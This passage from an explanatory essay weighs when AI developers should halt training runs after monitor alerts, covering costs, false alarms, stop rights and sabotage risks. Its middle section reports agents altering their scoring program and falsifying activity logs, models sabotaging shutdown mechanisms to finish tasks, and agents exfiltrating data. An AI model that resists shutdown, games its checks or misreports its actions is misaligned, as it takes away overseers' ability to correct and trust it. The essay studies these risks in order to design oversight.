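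The developer could pause the run as soon as an alert sounds. Or it could give staff 30 minutes to explain the alert and pause only if they can't, which is OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts.

| | Pause at once | Pause after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in a year | 100 | 24 |
| Hours lost | 234 | 108 |
| Cost | $11.7 million | $5.4 million |
| Cost per genuine alert | $2.34 million | $1.08 million |

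Pausing immediately costs an extra $1.26 million for each genuine alert and removes half an hour of exposure. The extra cost may be worth paying if an agent is breaking into another company's computers, but probably not if a model has found a way to cheat on a maths problem. A developer could therefore use an immediate trip for a few kinds of alert and the 30-minute rule for the rest.

Suppose also that one genuine alert in ten would lead to a serious incident if nobody stopped the run. By the break-even rule, pausing after 30 minutes is worthwhile if an incident costs more than $10.8 million, and pausing at once is worthwhile if it costs more than $23.4 million. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. If the imaginary run then stood idle for two weeks, that would add $16.8 million, for a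 total of $20.8 million to $31.8 million. The slower rule would clearly be worthwhile and the faster one might be, even before counting any harm to outsiders.

The result depends heavily on the number of false alarms. With ten times as many, the 30-minute rule would cost about $44 million and halt the run for a tenth of the year. That is a realistic worry for less serious alerts. According to LLMBase, OpenAI's earlier monitor sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers as moderate alerts. Better monitoring reduces the problem, but OpenAI estimated in its August announcement that its new monitors add roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models they watch.

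### Where the comparison with industry fails

A training run is easier to stop and restart safely than a refinery unit, so an AI developer can give more people the right to stop a run. But the latest saved copy of the model may already contain the problem, as Anthropic found in February, and restoring a saved copy cannot retrieve data that the model's agents have already stolen.

The danger is also harder to detect than the gas that Gonzales's crew smelled in Texas. A researcher's only evidence may be a strange line in a log, and the model may have written that line. Unlike gas, a model can also tamper with the tools used to monitor it. In the July 2026 tests, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified records of their activity, according to a United Nations scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite.

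Some models also resist being switched off. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task. In a benchmark of more realistic situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%. Perez cautions that such tests show what models can do but not how often they do it in practice. Even so, a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation, and responders should check from outside that the activity has ended.

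Since the people a model endangers are mostly outsiders, an employee who stops a run may gain nothing and still annoy the whole team. Protecting employees who stop work is therefore more important than on a rig, and the case for an outside supervisor is stronger. Outsiders also need a way to ask for a stop. Hugging Face's staff fought off the July attack without knowing where it came from, so they would not have known to call OpenAI even if it had offered a hotline. They could have called a contact point shared by all the developers.

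### Nuisance stops, sabotage and rivals

Some employees will stop runs for poor reasons. In the illustration, a groundless one-hour stop would cost $100,000, including the wasted hour. One a week would cost about $5.2 million a year, which is only 1.2% of what the run costs. A developer that hides or discourages the right to stop would be making the same choice as Washington's transit authority, which once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks. Perez reports that it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

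Deliberate misuse is a more serious concern. A rival's agent, or an employee opposed to the project, could try to delay it by inventing dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this risk and relies on senior approval to keep false stops brief, but a saboteur could still call one every day. The company could require a second person's agreement before anyone stops the same run twice on the same grounds, and could discipline people who knowingly invent a hazard. London's railway byelaws similarly let anyone use an emergency system but fine those who do so without reasonable cause. The AI company should punish only dishonesty, because a researcher who fears punishment for poor judgement will wait for proof before stopping a run.

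A named officer can misuse the power too, by stopping a colleague's safety research or approving a restart to meet a launch date. An outside supervisor might leak secrets or favour a future employer, and an attacker could trigger an automatic shutdown. Every stop and restart should therefore leave a record that neither the agent nor the person giving the order can alter.

The best objection to a long pause is that the developer may fall behind its competitors. When OpenAI announced its pause in reinforcement learning in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic later disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training that summer, so rivals may slow down more than they admit. Even so, Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that a pause lasting months probably needs an agreement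 between developers or a law.

A one-hour pause to explain an alarm does not need either. Even the 24 pauses in the illustration would take four and a half days out of a year.
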